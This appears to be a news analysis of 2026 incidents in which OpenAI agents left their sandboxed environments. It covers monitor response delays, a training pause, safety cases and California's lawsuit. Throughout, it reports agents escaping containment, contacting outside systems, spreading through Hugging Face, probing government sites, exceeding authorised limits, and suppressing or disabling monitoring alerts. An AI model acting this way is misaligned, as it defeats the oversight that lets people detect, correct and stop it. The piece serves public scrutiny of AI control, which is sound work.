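The estimate has the same weakness as Uber's simulation after the Tempe crash, because OpenAI already knew what the monitor had to find. More importantly, the staff on call in June received an alarm and traced it correctly but let the test continue. The rule that staff must pause a test if in doubt may matter more than the faster alarm.

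The changes were tested on 20 September, when an agent in a training run left its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the California complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until staff intervened. The contact seems to have done little harm. But the agents in July spread through Hugging Face in less than 13 hours, so a two-hour delay would have used up a good part of the time available to stop them.

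OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, except for work it specifically allowed. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) links the pause to the September incident, while *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) links it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

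OpenAI has also called for safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff looked for a reason to stop the test and did not find one, whereas a safety case would have required them to justify continuing. A case written that month would probably have relied on the assumption that the agents could not communicate, although one of OpenAI's teams had already seen evidence that they could. Somebody would therefore have to keep checking the assumptions after the test began, and a company that wants to continue a test has an interest in accepting its own argument.

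Outside oversight was weak at the time of the attack. California's law on the most advanced AI models did not require OpenAI to report the breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own findings. Investigators would look for causes in training, which OpenAI's agreement with METR had excluded. By comparison, the NTSB could investigate the Tempe crash without Uber setting the scope.

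### The lawsuit and later findings

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from those practices. He alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by the time he sued. Losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that it carried out a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations. If the larger figure is right, outsiders can judge the risk from only about a third of the incidents.

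OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support his point, but they are not a defense against the complaint that OpenAI kept testing after its own staff had seen agents leave their environment.

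The lawsuit also cites two findings that OpenAI published in the autumn. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both findings affect the time margin because the new half-hour limits start only once a monitor raises an alert.
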